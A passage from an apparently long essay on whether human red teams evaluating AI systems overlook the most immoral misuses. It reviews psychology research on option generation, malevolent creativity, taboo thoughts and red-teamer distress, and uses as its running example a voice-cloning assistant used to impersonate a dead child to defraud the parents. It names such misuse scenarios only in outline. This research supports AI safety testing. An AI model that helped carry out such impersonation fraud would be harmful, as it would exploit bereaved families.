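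Anyone asked to name some crimes can do so easily. If wrongness always worked the way bad health does, even common crimes would seldom come to mind. So either people don't treat wrongness like bad health, or the effect depends on what they are trying to think of.

### Lions, warthogs and murder

*What comes to mind?* (Mills and Phillips, 2022), an earlier conference paper, defends the second answer. Mills and Phillips have no data on crimes, but they offer the intuition that people who think of crimes probably think of murder before jaywalking, although jaywalking is much less bad. In their view, general value affects which dinners come to mind because value is what people usually need to know about a dinner. For other categories, they argue, other features are relevant and guide the search.

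To test this, the researchers first asked 123 people to list members of categories such as zoo animals, holidays, jobs and vegetables. Other participants described how pairs of members differed, which gave the researchers a set of features for each category, and rated how well each feature fitted each member. The features for zoo animals included being dangerous and having large feet for the animal's size. The researchers expected the second of these to be irrelevant.

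Another 300 people had 30 seconds to list as many members of a category with a particular feature as they could. The number and speed of their answers measured how naturally people think about the category in terms of that feature. The features that made this task easy also tended to predict which members had originally come to mind. The overall correlation was 0.61, but it ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

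Mills and Phillips regard more dangerous zoo animals as less valuable, yet these animals came to mind more often. A bad feature can therefore make something easier to think of. However, the categories they studied are mostly things rather than actions, and people can name a lion without imagining doing anything wrong.

### Two predictions for a threat list

The two theories make opposite predictions about an evaluator who sits down to list misuses of the voice-cloning assistant.

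If general value governs what comes to mind, harmful acts will be underrepresented even though the evaluator is looking for them. The evaluator will think of audiobooks and of patients who have lost their voices, then perhaps of prank calls, and will think of the cruellest frauds late or not at all. In an experiment that resembles this situation, Morris and colleagues asked 387 people to imagine that somebody had offered to cook for them, and to choose either the meal they would most want or the one they would least want. Participants looking for the worst meal were over six times more likely to think of a food they liked than participants looking for the best meal were to think of one they disliked.

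Part of that difference could arise because people like more dinners than they dislike. A version that used the twelve months of the year avoided this problem, and the effect was smaller but in the same direction. The researchers call this result preliminary because they collected the data in two batches and the effect was significant in only one of them. In both experiments, people chose equally well from the options that had come to mind, whether they were looking for the best or the worst.

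The other prediction is that the task changes which actions count as valuable. Someone looking for misuses wants harmful acts, so the gravest misuses would come to mind first, as murder does when people think of crimes. The evaluator would then list kidnappings and stolen elections, and would be more likely to forget prank calls. Moral impossibility bias would have little or no effect on option generation, or would have the opposite effect.

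A later experiment by Mills and Phillips suggests that the usual features of a category influence what comes to mind first more than a person's current purpose does. According to Nautilus, participants imagined taking children who were afraid of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, dangerous animals still came to mind first, and participants then settled on something cute.

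So telling an evaluator to look for harm probably isn't enough. The second prediction holds only if the evaluator already thinks of AI misuse as a category whose members differ mainly in how harmful they are. Experienced red-teamers may well think this way, but a volunteer at a first public exercise might instead search through things people do with a voice, where usefulness and fun are more likely to be the relevant features. The hypothesis would then apply better to novices than to professionals, and the wording of the brief could matter a lot.

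Both theories may also be right, but about different parts of the task. Evaluators might think of a broad category of harm, such as fraud or terrorism, because it is grave. They might then fill it in by imagining what a person would actually do, and here general value would make milder acts more likely to come to mind. Their list would have alarming headings but rather tame examples. This is speculation, but it would explain how a list could include biological weapons and still omit an intimate cruelty that needs no special skill.

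The missing case of the dead child doesn't favour either theory. General value could explain its absence, but so could relevance, because the case isn't a typical voice fraud, just as a warthog isn't a typical zoo animal. Among equally typical scenarios, general value implies that the worse ones come to mind less often than the others, while relevance implies that they come to mind at least as often.

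### Counting immoral options

The simplest evidence would be a count of how often people mention immoral options when they can list anything they like. No published study seems to report such a count, but several have collected lists that a researcher could use to make one.

The closest study is *Representations of what's possible reflect others' epistemic states* (Kirfel, Mandelkern and Phillips, 2025). In it, 420 people read short stories about someone with a problem and were asked to suggest five things that person could do. In one story, Brad and his friends are lost in the Canadian wilderness with little food and water left. Participants then rated how probable, morally acceptable and normal each of their own suggestions would be. The method comes from *Domain-general modal spaces play a foundational role throughout high-level cognition* (Hecht and Phillips, 2022), which found that both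 what is usual and what is right influence which actions people think of.

Kirfel and colleagues varied whether the person in the story knew a relevant fact, such as that a town was five miles away. On the three ratings combined, participants' first suggestion was their best, or tied for best, 49 per cent of the time when the person knew the fact and 43 per cent of the time when the person didn't. Suggestions got worse as the list went on.

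The effect of morality is less certain. With the other two ratings controlled for, suggestions rated as more moral came significantly earlier when the person in the story did not know the fact (p = .02), but not when the person knew it (p = .08). Probability was a much stronger predictor in both conditions. The analysis also covers only acts that people listed, so if the worst acts never came to mind, the study would underestimate the effect of morality.

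For a second experiment, the researchers wanted some actions that people don't normally think of, so they wrote their own, including one in which Brad steals all the food and water. This suggests that they didn't expect to find many such actions in the lists, but it doesn't show how many there were.

Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) collected longer lists in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*. They asked 477 people for six or eight options for problems such as a sick partner who needs a medicine that the couple can't afford. Stealing the medicine is an obvious immoral option, but they don't report how many people listed it. In one of the three studies, participants rated how moral their options were, and these ratings fell as the list went on. Ratings of how rational the options were also fell. People may hold immoral options back until they have used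 up the decent ones, or they may just run out of good ideas.

Later options also varied more from person to person. This is encouraging for evaluators, because longer lists from several people should overlap less. But individuals began to repeat themselves across problems. One participant, for example, included "do nothing" among the later answers to two unrelated problems.

Kirfel and colleagues have published their data, so it would be fairly easy to count the suggestions that participants rated as immoral. The count would only be a baseline, because people asked to solve Brad's problem have little reason to suggest stealing the food, which is seldom a good way to help a group of lost hikers. An evaluator, however, has to think of what a thief would do.

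## Predicting what wrongdoers will do

In the experiments on possibility, people judged what someone like Josh could do about a broken-down car. A red-teamer has to predict what a person who means harm will do, and people may think about such a person differently. For example, anyone who locks a bicycle has already considered that somebody could steal it.

### A second way of thinking

Cushman raised this worry himself when the 2017 study appeared. In Neuroscience News' *The Impossibility of Immorality*, he asks whether the default isn't "a horrible blind spot", since anyone who assumed that others couldn't act immorally would be easy to cheat. He and Phillips suggest that people may switch between two systems. Morality limits the one they use to govern their own actions and predict what those close to them will do, but not the one they use to consider how others might harm them.

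The same article describes an intuitive way of thinking that excludes immoral options and a more deliberate one that excludes only physically impossible ones. If only speed matters, an evaluator thinking about criminals starts with too few options and has to correct for it. There may be nothing to correct if the options instead depend on whom the evaluator is thinking about, because the evaluator then considers immoral options from the start.

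The two-systems idea is a suggestion from an interview. The experiments don't test it, and their results fit it a little awkwardly. Josh was neither the participant nor the participant's friend, yet hurried participants still called his immoral options impossible. Perhaps they put themselves in Josh's position because they were thinking about how to solve his problem. If so, the effect depends on whose position a person takes, not on how close they are to the people they are thinking about.

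An evaluator could try to solve the fraudster's problem, much as participants solved Josh's, by asking "How could a fraudster make money with this voice-cloning assistant?", or look out for a threat by asking "What could somebody do to my parents with it?" Impersonating a dead child answers both questions, but on this reading of the suggestion it should come to mind more easily in response to the second. That would count against the common advice to think like an attacker. No published study seems to have compared the two questions.

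### Possibility in wartime

Watkins and Brandt replicated the basic result and also used Phillips and Cushman's timed task to test whether it holds for events set in a war, where a soldier may kill enemy combatants but not civilians. If people's default judgments of what is possible follow the rules of the situation, killing a combatant should seem possible at once, whereas killing a passer-by in peacetime does not.

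The war setting did not influence the effect in the way Watkins and Brandt expected. This is probably not because people ignore war when they make moral judgments. In three studies with 263, 557 and 793 people, Watkins and Laham (2019) found that observers thought it more acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five in war than in peace, especially if the person sacrificed belonged to the decision-maker's outgroup.

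Default judgments may be slow to adapt. Participants had spent their lives treating killing as wrong and only a few minutes imagining a war. Similarly, in the experiment with months by Morris and colleagues, values people had learned earlier kept influencing them in a new task. If this is the explanation, describing a ruthless attacker in the brief won't be enough to change an evaluator's defaults. But there are more mundane explanations. For example, participants in a hurry may not have taken in who was a combatant.

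The experiment also differs from red teaming because Watkins and Brandt changed the rules. The rules of war allow a soldier to kill an enemy combatant, whereas a fraudster breaks rules that everyone still accepts. A study of attackers would need to keep the rules the same and change the person's intentions, for instance by telling participants that Josh is a professional thief. The war result therefore can't show that moral impossibility bias affects people who are thinking about an attacker. It also doesn't confirm the reassuring idea that a violent setting removes the bias, which the expected result would have made more plausible.

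### Suspecting the worst

There is better evidence that people are quick to suspect others. *Promiscuous condemnation* (Hester, Payne and Gray, 2020) reports nine experiments in which people readily assumed that ambiguous actions were immoral. In most of them, participants decided whether actions described with invented verbs, as in "John pelled Mary", were immoral.

In the first experiment, 54 people called 52 per cent of these actions immoral when John did them to somebody and 24 per cent when he did them alone. In another, 81 people called 60 per cent immoral if John acted on purpose, 12 per cent if he acted by accident, and 42 per cent if the sentence didn't say. When the sentence included Mary but didn't mention intention, the answers were much closer to those for deliberate actions than to those for accidents. People called the actions immoral even more often if Mary screamed or sobbed.

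A rate of about half could come from guessing, since someone who knows nothing about pelling might choose each of the two answers half the time. The experiments with time pressure are more convincing. Among 110 people, those who had five seconds to answer called 49 per cent of the invented actions immoral. Those who had 1.5 seconds called 67 per cent immoral, whereas guessing would have kept the rate near 50 per cent.

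The last experiment used real sentences, such as "He grabbed the knife", that most people in a pilot study had judged innocent. Participants called 28 per cent of them immoral when they had five seconds to answer and 44 per cent when they had 1.5 seconds. To explain the difference, Hester and colleagues used a model in which a person succeeds in judging a sentence by its content with probability C, and otherwise falls back on an assumption and answers "immoral" with probability A. The chance of answering "immoral" is C + A(1 − C) for sentences that probably describe a wrong and A(1 − C) for those that only might. Subtracting the second from the first gives C, and dividing the second by 1 − C gives A.

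Time pressure reduced control (C) from 0.47 to 0.31. An A of 0.5 would mean no leaning either way. People who had time leaned slightly towards suspicion (A = 0.54), and those under time pressure leaned further (A = 0.65), though the difference was not quite significant (p = .08).

Having only about a second and a half to answer therefore makes people deny that immoral actions are possible in one set of experiments, and assume that someone has just committed one in the other. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Participants judge what Josh could do about his problem before he has acted, whereas they interpret something John has already done. People can be reluctant to consider immoral actions as options and still be quick to suspect one when they see something odd.

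Evaluators both read logs and write misuse scenarios. An evaluator who reads a log in which a user asks the voice-cloning assistant to speak as a particular child may well suspect something sinister. When the same evaluator writes misuse scenarios from scratch, there is no odd request to interpret. The experiments on suspicion are therefore mainly relevant to reading logs.

People can also suspect wrongdoing without imagining a specific act. Participants could call pelling immoral with no particular wrong in mind. In three of the experiments they first had to guess what the verbs meant, but the analysis concerns how they then rated John's character. An evaluator could likewise be certain that criminals will abuse the assistant and still fail to think of the case of the dead child.

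Hester and colleagues tested only cases of one individual acting on another, not groups or machines. But their results count against any version of the hypothesis in which people generally think too well of strangers. The results also fit the suggestion that people have a less trusting way of thinking about others. Hester and colleagues give this way of thinking a similar purpose, since a bystander who assumes the worst is ready to help if needed.

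### Harmful ideas on request

A more direct check is to ask people for harmful ideas. Psychologists study this as malevolent creativity, which Cropley and colleagues define as creativity used to deliberately harm others. In *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?* (Perchtold‐Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2020), 105 people, mostly students, imagined four provocations: a neighbour promises to pay for help with renovations and then denies having promised, a rude classmate spills coffee on an expensive book, a roommate throws a party during exams, and a romantic rival behaves unfairly.

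For each provocation, participants had three minutes to write as many original ideas as they could for getting back at the culprit without anyone tracing the act to them. The researchers told them that the situations were hypothetical and that they could list ideas they would never act on, to make them less reluctant to write harmful ideas.

On average, participants produced 16.4 different ideas that four raters considered at least slightly malevolent, or about four per provocation. Individual totals ranged from one to 36. About 91 per cent of all the ideas qualified. Some were trivial, such as ignoring the neighbour the next time he needed something, but one was to hire local criminals to ambush the culprit and beat him up, which shows that people can think of serious crimes within a few minutes and without training.

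People rarely come up with harmful ideas unprompted. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, a review, separates harmful ideas that researchers ask for from those that appear in ordinary creativity tests. In one common test, people list original uses for an everyday object, and raters count the harmful ones, such as using a brick as a weapon. Perchtold‐Stefan and colleagues describe such answers as extremely limited in number. This is the closest thing to the missing count of immoral options in open-ended lists, although thinking of uses for an object is quite different from thinking of ways out of trouble.

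Plainly asking people for harmful ideas therefore makes a very large difference. It also did so in a separate study, *The Effect of Infectious Disease Threat on Malevolent Creativity*, where people had eight minutes to plan secret revenge on a noisy roommate and 89 per cent of their ideas were at least slightly malevolent. If people mostly thought of generally valuable options whatever the task, they should have struggled more to come up with harmful ones. The results favour the other prediction, that someone who wants harmful ideas will mostly think of harmful ones.

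However, the victim in these tasks has always done something to deserve harm, which makes harming them unusually easy to contemplate. Many people would consider a small act of revenge on a dishonest neighbour fair, but would not think the same of robbing bereaved parents. The hypothesis concerns acts the evaluator considers morally forbidden, and some of the ideas in these studies may not have felt forbidden.

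*The inhibitory effect of moral emotions on malevolent creativity* uses a task that is a little closer to red teaming, because participants think of ideas for someone else to carry out. In the scenario, Wei runs into Ming, breaks his computer and leaves without apologizing, and participants have five minutes to help Ming take revenge. But Ming has been wronged, and evaluators would need a task in which participants work out how someone with no grievance might harm someone who has done nothing wrong.

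The ideas in the Austrian study were also fairly mild, with an average malevolence of 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 4. People may have avoided the worst options, or they may simply have kept their revenge in proportion to minor offenses such as a spilled coffee. The number of ideas also doesn't measure coverage, since someone could list sixteen acts of revenge and still miss all the ones that a truly vindictive person would think of first.

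### Who thinks of more harm

Perchtold‐Stefan and colleagues also examined who did well at their task. Their main score counted only ideas that were both malevolent and at least moderately original, which averaged 5.4 per person. People scored higher if they produced many ideas in an ordinary creativity test (r = 0.36), arrived somewhat angry (r = 0.30), or, above all, scored high on antagonism (r = 0.42), a personality trait that includes being manipulative and deceitful. Men scored higher than women, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for personality.

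Creativity, antagonism and anger each independently predicted scores, and together they explained 28 per cent of the variation in an analysis that controlled for gender. The study was correlational, so it can't show whether making people angry would improve their lists.

The link with antagonism is worrying for red teams because they have to anticipate people who are probably more antagonistic than they are. When Phillips and Cushman published their study, Phillips wondered whether people with psychopathic tendencies would show the effect of morality on possibility. If they don't, an offender may immediately think of an option that a kind evaluator thinks of late or never. But nobody in the Austrian study was an offender, and most participants scored low on antagonism.

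It is also unclear whether the antagonistic participants thought of more harmful ideas or were just more willing to write them down. Perchtold‐Stefan and colleagues doubt that willingness is the whole explanation, because more antagonistic participants wrote down more ideas (r = 0.30), not only nastier ones. This isn't a strong argument, because the count included only ideas that were at least slightly malevolent, so participants who kept their harmful ideas to themselves would also have had lower counts.

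Ordinary creativity mattered nearly as much as antagonism, so a company that wants longer lists of threats can look for people who have a lot of ideas, without having to hire manipulative ones.

### Imagining an incompetent offender

An evaluator who does think of an offender may still underestimate how capable real offenders are. Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, compared three ways people might see wrongdoers: as less competent (the "inept sinner"), as more competent because morals don't constrain them (the "evil genius"), or as people whose competence is unrelated to their morality. Most people believe they judge the two separately. In a pilot study with 98 participants, 82 per cent said in every case that a man's private wrongs, such as shoplifting or cheating on his wife, gave them no information about how well he did his job.

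In a study by Stellar and Willer, 490 students read about men who had done something moral or immoral outside work, and rated how good the men were at their jobs from 0 to 10. The men who had acted immorally averaged 4.6, and those who had acted morally averaged 7.4. A comparison group read about men who had failed to learn a skill such as swimming, and rated them 6.3 on average, so the low rating for wrongdoers was not just a reaction to any unflattering fact. However, the immoral acts were probably more negative than failing to swim, and Stellar and Willer acknowledge that they couldn't control for this.

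In another study, participants judged someone they believed had cheated in an earlier experiment. They rated him as less competent in general, and particularly poor at social tasks such as leading a group or working with others. This may be partly because other people had caught him. But the effect also appeared in the first study described above, which never mentioned whether anyone had found out.

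Stellar and Willer think the reason is social intelligence, which is skill in understanding other people and handling social situations. Someone who harms others seems not to understand them. When the researchers presented an immoral person as highly socially intelligent, the effect disappeared.

This would be an unfortunate mistake to make about fraud, which depends on understanding what the victim will believe. An evaluator might think of someone impersonating a dead child and consider it possible, but imagine a clumsy attempt that no parent would fall for and dismiss the scenario as unlikely to work. This error is separate from moral impossibility bias. It affects the third of the five steps, where the evaluator decides whether a threat is worth testing, and it might also lead testers to give up after a few unconvincing attempts.

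Underrating the offender can make a threat look larger. If the evaluator imagines someone who could never manage the fraud alone, the assistant's help will seem more important, and the evaluator may rank the scenario higher. The evaluator would be likely to miss the danger from skilled offenders, who need only a little help.

The finding may not apply to offenders. Participants rated teachers, bankers and students, not how well criminals commit crimes, and someone may think that a thief would make a bad teacher but is good at stealing. Evaluators also often describe an attacker's skills. If a scenario says that a fraudster is good at reading people, the last study by Stellar and Willer suggests that the fraudster's immorality will no longer lower estimates of their ability.

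People's impressions of the AI system could cause a related error. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett) found, in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people, that people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence. An evaluator who does this might expect a more capable assistant to recognize a cruel request and refuse it. However, participants in one of the pilot studies who read that a breakthrough had made an AI more intelligent also rated it as more dangerous.

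### Ordinary, extreme and unfamiliar wrongs

The hypothesis looks weak for ordinary wrongs such as lying, petty theft and sabotage when people are asked for harmful ideas. People easily think of these acts when they have a reason to, and they suspect others of them on little evidence. A limited version of the hypothesis may hold when nobody has asked. A team filling in a worksheet about legitimate uses of the voice-cloning assistant is much like someone listing uses for a brick, and may mention few crimes of any kind.

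The evidence on extreme wrongs is more mixed. If the effect that Watkins and Brandt replicated is stronger for worse acts, evaluators should miss extreme wrongs most often. Most revenge ideas are mild, which fits this prediction, but a sense of proportion explains it equally well. Evaluators also routinely list biological weapons, so the hypothesis is worth keeping only for extreme acts that no framework, news story or colleague has already suggested.

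The studies in this section offer the least reassurance about unfamiliar wrongs. The revenge tasks used familiar quarrels with neighbours and roommates, so participants could draw on things they had seen, done or at least wished for. People have little like that to draw on when they consider what a stranger could do with a dead child's voice. General suspicion doesn't make up for this, because an evaluator can suspect that something bad may happen without knowing what.

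The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for unprovoked acts that are both unfamiliar and very wrong. It is also hardest to prove for such acts, because people overlook unfamiliar acts of every kind. None of these studies compared unfamiliar acts that differed only in how wrong they were, and this version of the hypothesis remains plausible mainly because nobody has tested it.

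## Reluctance to imagine or voice a wrong

An evaluator may think of the case of the dead child and still leave it off the list. The idea may have been so unpleasant that the evaluator moved on before working it out. The evaluator may have tried to picture how the fraud would go and failed. Or the evaluator may have had a clear idea but not wanted colleagues to know who came up with it. None of these evaluators believes the fraud is impossible, so none shows moral impossibility bias.

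### Thinking about forbidden trades

People sometimes object to even thinking about certain things. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* using sacred values, which a community considers too important for anyone to weigh against ordinary goods such as money. They predicted that anyone who considers such a comparison, even briefly and only to reject it, will feel contaminated and try to make up for it, an effort they call moral cleansing.

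In their first experiment, they asked 127 students from campus political groups to judge routine deals, such as buying a house or paying a cleaner, and taboo deals that put a price on something sacred, such as a vote, a human organ or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones, though libertarians expressed little outrage at either kind.

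The students also said how willing they would be to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before judging the deals and half afterwards. Among liberals, willingness averaged 4.35 for those who answered before and 5.68 for those who answered afterwards. Among conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. Merely contemplating the deals seems to have made the students want to reaffirm their values. But Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that reading about the deals may simply have made the students take the threat of a market in babies more seriously.

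The second experiment is more relevant to people whose job is to think about wrongdoing. The researchers told 228 people about Robert, a hospital manager who can either pay a million dollars for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on other hospital needs. Robert decides either quickly or after much thought, depending on the version. Participants were most outraged when he thought for a long time and then spent the money on other needs (5.71 out of 7). Even when he saved the boy, long deliberation raised average outrage from 1.51 to 3.43.

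The effect reversed when Robert had to choose between the lives of two boys. Participants then thought better of him if he took his time. They objected to long deliberation only when he was weighing a child's life against money.

An evaluator has to think at length about forbidden acts to write a useful scenario. But Robert was deciding what to do himself, while an evaluator who works out how somebody could defraud bereaved parents isn't considering doing it. The last experiment is closer to the evaluator's task in this respect, because participants only had to consider what might have happened. Tetlock and colleagues asked 225 students about alternative versions of the life of Jesus. In one, Joseph doesn't believe the angel, so Jesus grows up without a father and becomes a different person. The students rated how easily they could imagine the starting point, and whether the consequence would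 follow.

Christian fundamentalists resisted these suggestions much more than any other group (7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 for the next group). They were also the most outraged and the most inclined to plan more support for religious causes afterwards. When the same reasoning concerned ordinary people, such as a child whose father leaves home, they answered like the other students.

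This looks much like moral impossibility bias, since people with a strong commitment found it hard to accept that a forbidden event could have happened. However, someone who believes that God planned the life of Jesus has a factual reason to think it couldn't easily have gone differently, while evaluators have no comparable reason to think bereaved parents are safe from fraud.

Another of the experiments supports the opposite conclusion. In it, 199 students judged whether an insurer should charge more in towns with more fires and burglaries. Liberal students objected most strongly when they learned that the residents of those towns were mostly Black, but they were no more likely than other students to dispute the figures. They refused on moral grounds to use the information but still believed it. If evaluators behave like this, those who leave out a vile act know that somebody could commit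 it.

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the forbidden thought, so we can't tell from the results whether people avoid such thoughts on their own. People may be unable to avoid them even if they try. Tetlock and colleagues mention research by Wegner, who found that the harder people try not to think about a taboo topic, the harder it becomes to stop. An evaluator who is horrified by an idea might therefore keep returning to it.

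The aversion also depends on how people describe the thought. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it once somebody presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Red teaming arguably already has such a description, because its purpose is to protect the victims. That description should make it easier to think at length about a cruel fraud, although nobody seems to have tested this.

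### Unthinkable or merely repellent

People use "unthinkable" for anything from a serious crime to a disgusting meal. *Unthinkable actions* (2026), an article in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, defines the word more narrowly. An action is unthinkable for a person if and only if they judge that they should never treat any consideration as a reason for doing it. The article distinguishes this from cases where an extremely negative psychological reaction stops someone from acting.

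For example, a person terrified of needles may find giving an injection so repellent that they can't do it, even though they fully accept that there are good reasons to. Robbing bereaved parents is unthinkable to someone who may contemplate it calmly but would never count the money as a reason to do it. In the article's sense, an unthinkable act must also be one the person is able to do, so unthinkability isn't a kind of impossibility.

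The definition concerns a person's reasons for their own actions. An evaluator who would never treat the money as a reason can still see that a fraudster would. Finding the act unthinkable therefore doesn't justify leaving it off the list, and evaluators who leave it off should correct the mistake when reminded that the question is what a criminal would do.

Such a reminder probably wouldn't reduce revulsion much. The thought of a dead child's voice on the telephone is upsetting no matter who placed the call, and an evaluator who stops thinking about it because it is upsetting hasn't confused themselves with the criminal. Time away from the task or a colleague to share it with seems more likely to help.

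### Imagining that a wrong is right

*Impossible or improbable* reports a study of how easily adults can imagine worlds that differ from ours. Participants read brief descriptions of worlds in which morality worked differently, unlikely events occurred, or a self-contradictory statement was true. Participants found the morally deviant worlds significantly harder to imagine than the unlikely ones and significantly easier than the contradictory ones. Asked whether the morally deviant worlds were impossible or improbable, most chose improbable, but those who had given such a world the maximum difficulty rating called it impossible.

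The study asked people to imagine that morality itself was different, so it doesn't show that evaluators will struggle to imagine very immoral acts. Readers of crime novels imagine murders easily, but they would have trouble if the narrator sincerely added that the murder was kind. A reader can imagine a murder by supposing different facts about who did what. Imagining that the murder was right is harder because the reader has to suspend a moral judgment while the facts stay the same, and it isn't obvious what would make the murder right.

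An evaluator only has to imagine the crime. In the running example, the evaluator imagines a fraudster taking the parents' money, and the fraud is still wrong. The study therefore gives little reason to expect gaps in a threat list. It may be relevant to offenders who are convinced they are doing good, such as terrorists, because the evaluator has to understand how the act looks to them. Even then, the evaluator only has to imagine that somebody believes the act is right, not that it is right.

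The link between having difficulty imagining a world and judging it impossible is hard to interpret. People may call a world impossible because they tried to imagine it and failed, or they may report difficulty because they have already decided it is impossible. If difficulty comes first, an evaluator who can't picture a fraud might conclude that nobody could carry it out.

In most cases, evaluators probably struggle to picture a scenario because they lack relevant experience, rather than for moral reasons. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities tried to make chatbots produce the prejudices that people like them face. One participant, a private tutor, invented a parent who interviews a tutor from such a university and afterwards disparages the tutor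 to a friend on the phone. A tester from a prestigious university could have invented this scene, but would have had less experience to draw on. Likewise, an evaluator who has never lost a child may not see why a parent would stay on the line.

### What an idea gives away

People who think of a vile misuse and picture it clearly may still keep it to themselves. *Inverse option generation* suggests a reason. The experiments on option generation found that people tend to think of options that are common and that they value. *Inverse option generation* examines whether ordinary people know this and use it to infer what someone else values.

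In their example, a friend is deciding what to cook for a vegetarian couple and says, "maybe pizza, burritos, or penne alfredo?" before settling on a stir-fry. Pizza and burritos are common enough to come to anyone's mind, but penne alfredo is less common, so the listener may infer that the friend particularly loves it, even though the friend didn't choose it. Participants made this kind of inference across four studies.

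A red-teamer might therefore withhold a vile idea for fear of what colleagues would infer from it. Colleagues would learn nothing about someone who suggested prank calls, because anyone might think of them. Impersonating a dead child is a less common idea, so they might wonder why this person thought of it. This is an inference from the studies, which didn't involve red-teamers or, as far as the published summary shows, immoral options.

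If the inference is right, evaluators will mainly withhold ideas that are both unusual and very wrong. Moral impossibility bias also seemed most plausible for those acts, so self-censorship could leave the same gap in a list even if people had no bias about what is possible. Letting people list ideas anonymously should bring out the ones they withheld, but it won't bring out ideas that never came to mind.

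The fear may not be strong in red teaming. The friend was choosing a dinner, so a stray suggestion needed some explanation. A red-teamer's job explains the suggestion, because the job is to think of vile acts. Colleagues may even admire a nasty idea, as they would a clever attack in computer security. The fear is probably greater in a meeting with managers or lawyers, or for a volunteer nobody knows.

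An account in *Organization Matters* suggests that colleagues care who presents unpleasant material. A woman who tests e-commerce systems said that people in the room became slightly uncomfortable when a man showed the team pornographic output, but that it felt much more normal when a woman showed the same thing. The discomfort must therefore have come from what people associated with the presenter. This is one person's recollection, though, and it concerns showing a model's output, not suggesting a new misuse.

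### Distress among red-teamers

Research on the wellbeing of AI red-teamers might show whether any of this happens in practice. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues from earlier research, with no participants of its own, that red-teaming could harm the people who do it. Content moderators mostly look at harmful material, whereas red-teamers play a malicious person and help to create it. The paper argues that this could cause moral injury, which is guilt or shame about having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs.

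Red-teamers know that no real person gets hurt, but they may still find the work distressing. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman. The participants knew that she wasn't real but still showed signs of stress, though less so when she communicated only by text.

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence in *AURA*. In the summer of 2023, they surveyed 67 people in content moderation, data labelling and red teaming, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming. The interviews and written answers describe moral injury, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how white supremacists talk. The researchers also found that the better people were at making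 a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves.

The survey averages were milder. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare (2.56 on a seven-point scale), though most respondents weren't red-teamers. When the researchers presented their findings to 14 content workers in workshops, moral injury was among the three problems that drew the least agreement. Pendse and colleagues also note that red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

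In one interview in the AURA study, a red-teamer who worked from a prepared list of prompts liked being able to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." People seem to feel that having a vile idea reflects on them, which resembles the inference about penne alfredo except that they draw it about themselves. A prepared list spares them from having to think of one. If many red-teamers prefer such lists for this reason, they will think of fewer new misuses, but the interview doesn't show that this red-teamer left anything out.

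Kim and colleagues found that participants' distress rose sharply over a 45-minute session (Cohen's d = 1.08). Negative emotions rose about as much, and participants thought less well of their own group afterwards, though not of themselves. Five of the 20 participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The study had no comparison group, so part of the change could reflect 45 minutes of hard and sometimes frustrating work.

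Distress didn't make most of them want to stop. Fourteen said the session was too short, and only one asked to end it early. Together they made 82 attempts, of which they judged 52 successful. The recruiters had warned these volunteers about offensive content, and the researchers had turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, so the study probably understates how often people would avoid such work. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they had thought of an attack and decided not to try it.

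The clearest case of avoidance is again in *Organization Matters*, which draws on interviews with 17 people who do or study red teaming. According to the same woman, men originally did most of her company's tests for AI-generated pornography. Men who said they were uncomfortable moved to other work or left, and women took over, so the testing continued.

None of these studies shows that red-teamers left out a scenario because it distressed them or offended their morals. The studies weren't designed to look for omissions, and most of the people interviewed were still doing the work. Much of the distress also came from harmful material participants had managed to produce, so somebody had already thought of the misuse and tested it.

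Quiet avoidance may be more common where people can't openly decline. In the non-empirical essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note that a company's own employees may not be in a position to refuse a red-teaming request. These employees could still avoid the worst scenarios by making a few weak attempts at them and spending the rest of the day on milder ones. One interviewee in the AURA study recommended asking new workers what they are comfortable with and offering them other assignments. This would protect the workers and let the company see which misuses still need a tester.

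## What human red teams miss, and why

A red team's list of misuses will have gaps if testers overlook, avoid or withhold some of them. Practitioners and critics agree that these lists do have gaps, but that alone doesn't show why. If moral impossibility bias is a cause, worse misuses should be missing more often than others that are equally difficult and familiar. Most of the evidence concerns other influences, such as who the testers are and what organizers ask them to find, and some of these could produce a similar pattern.

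### Accounts from red-teamers

*Organization Matters* describes in detail how organizations decide what to test, based on interviews with 17 people who worked in or close to red teaming in China. They included company employees, outsourced testers, university researchers and an outside expert on crisis management. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Their accounts may therefore not apply to the specialist teams at the largest AI companies.

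The researchers argue that working closely with developers narrows red-teamers' ideas and leads them to attacks the developers have already prepared for. Their main evidence is the opinion of the interviewee mentioned earlier that colleagues who work this way become less creative. He was a 22-year-old university researcher, so he may have been describing other people's habits more than his own.

Even if he is right, he was talking about ways to attack a model, which are different from misuse scenarios. A tester could find a dozen new ways to get the voice-cloning assistant to imitate a child without ever asking who would want to do that. The crisis expert recalled a manager telling the team to use their imaginations, because the engineers would already have fixed any strategy posted online. The manager was also asking for new attacks, not for new victims or motives.

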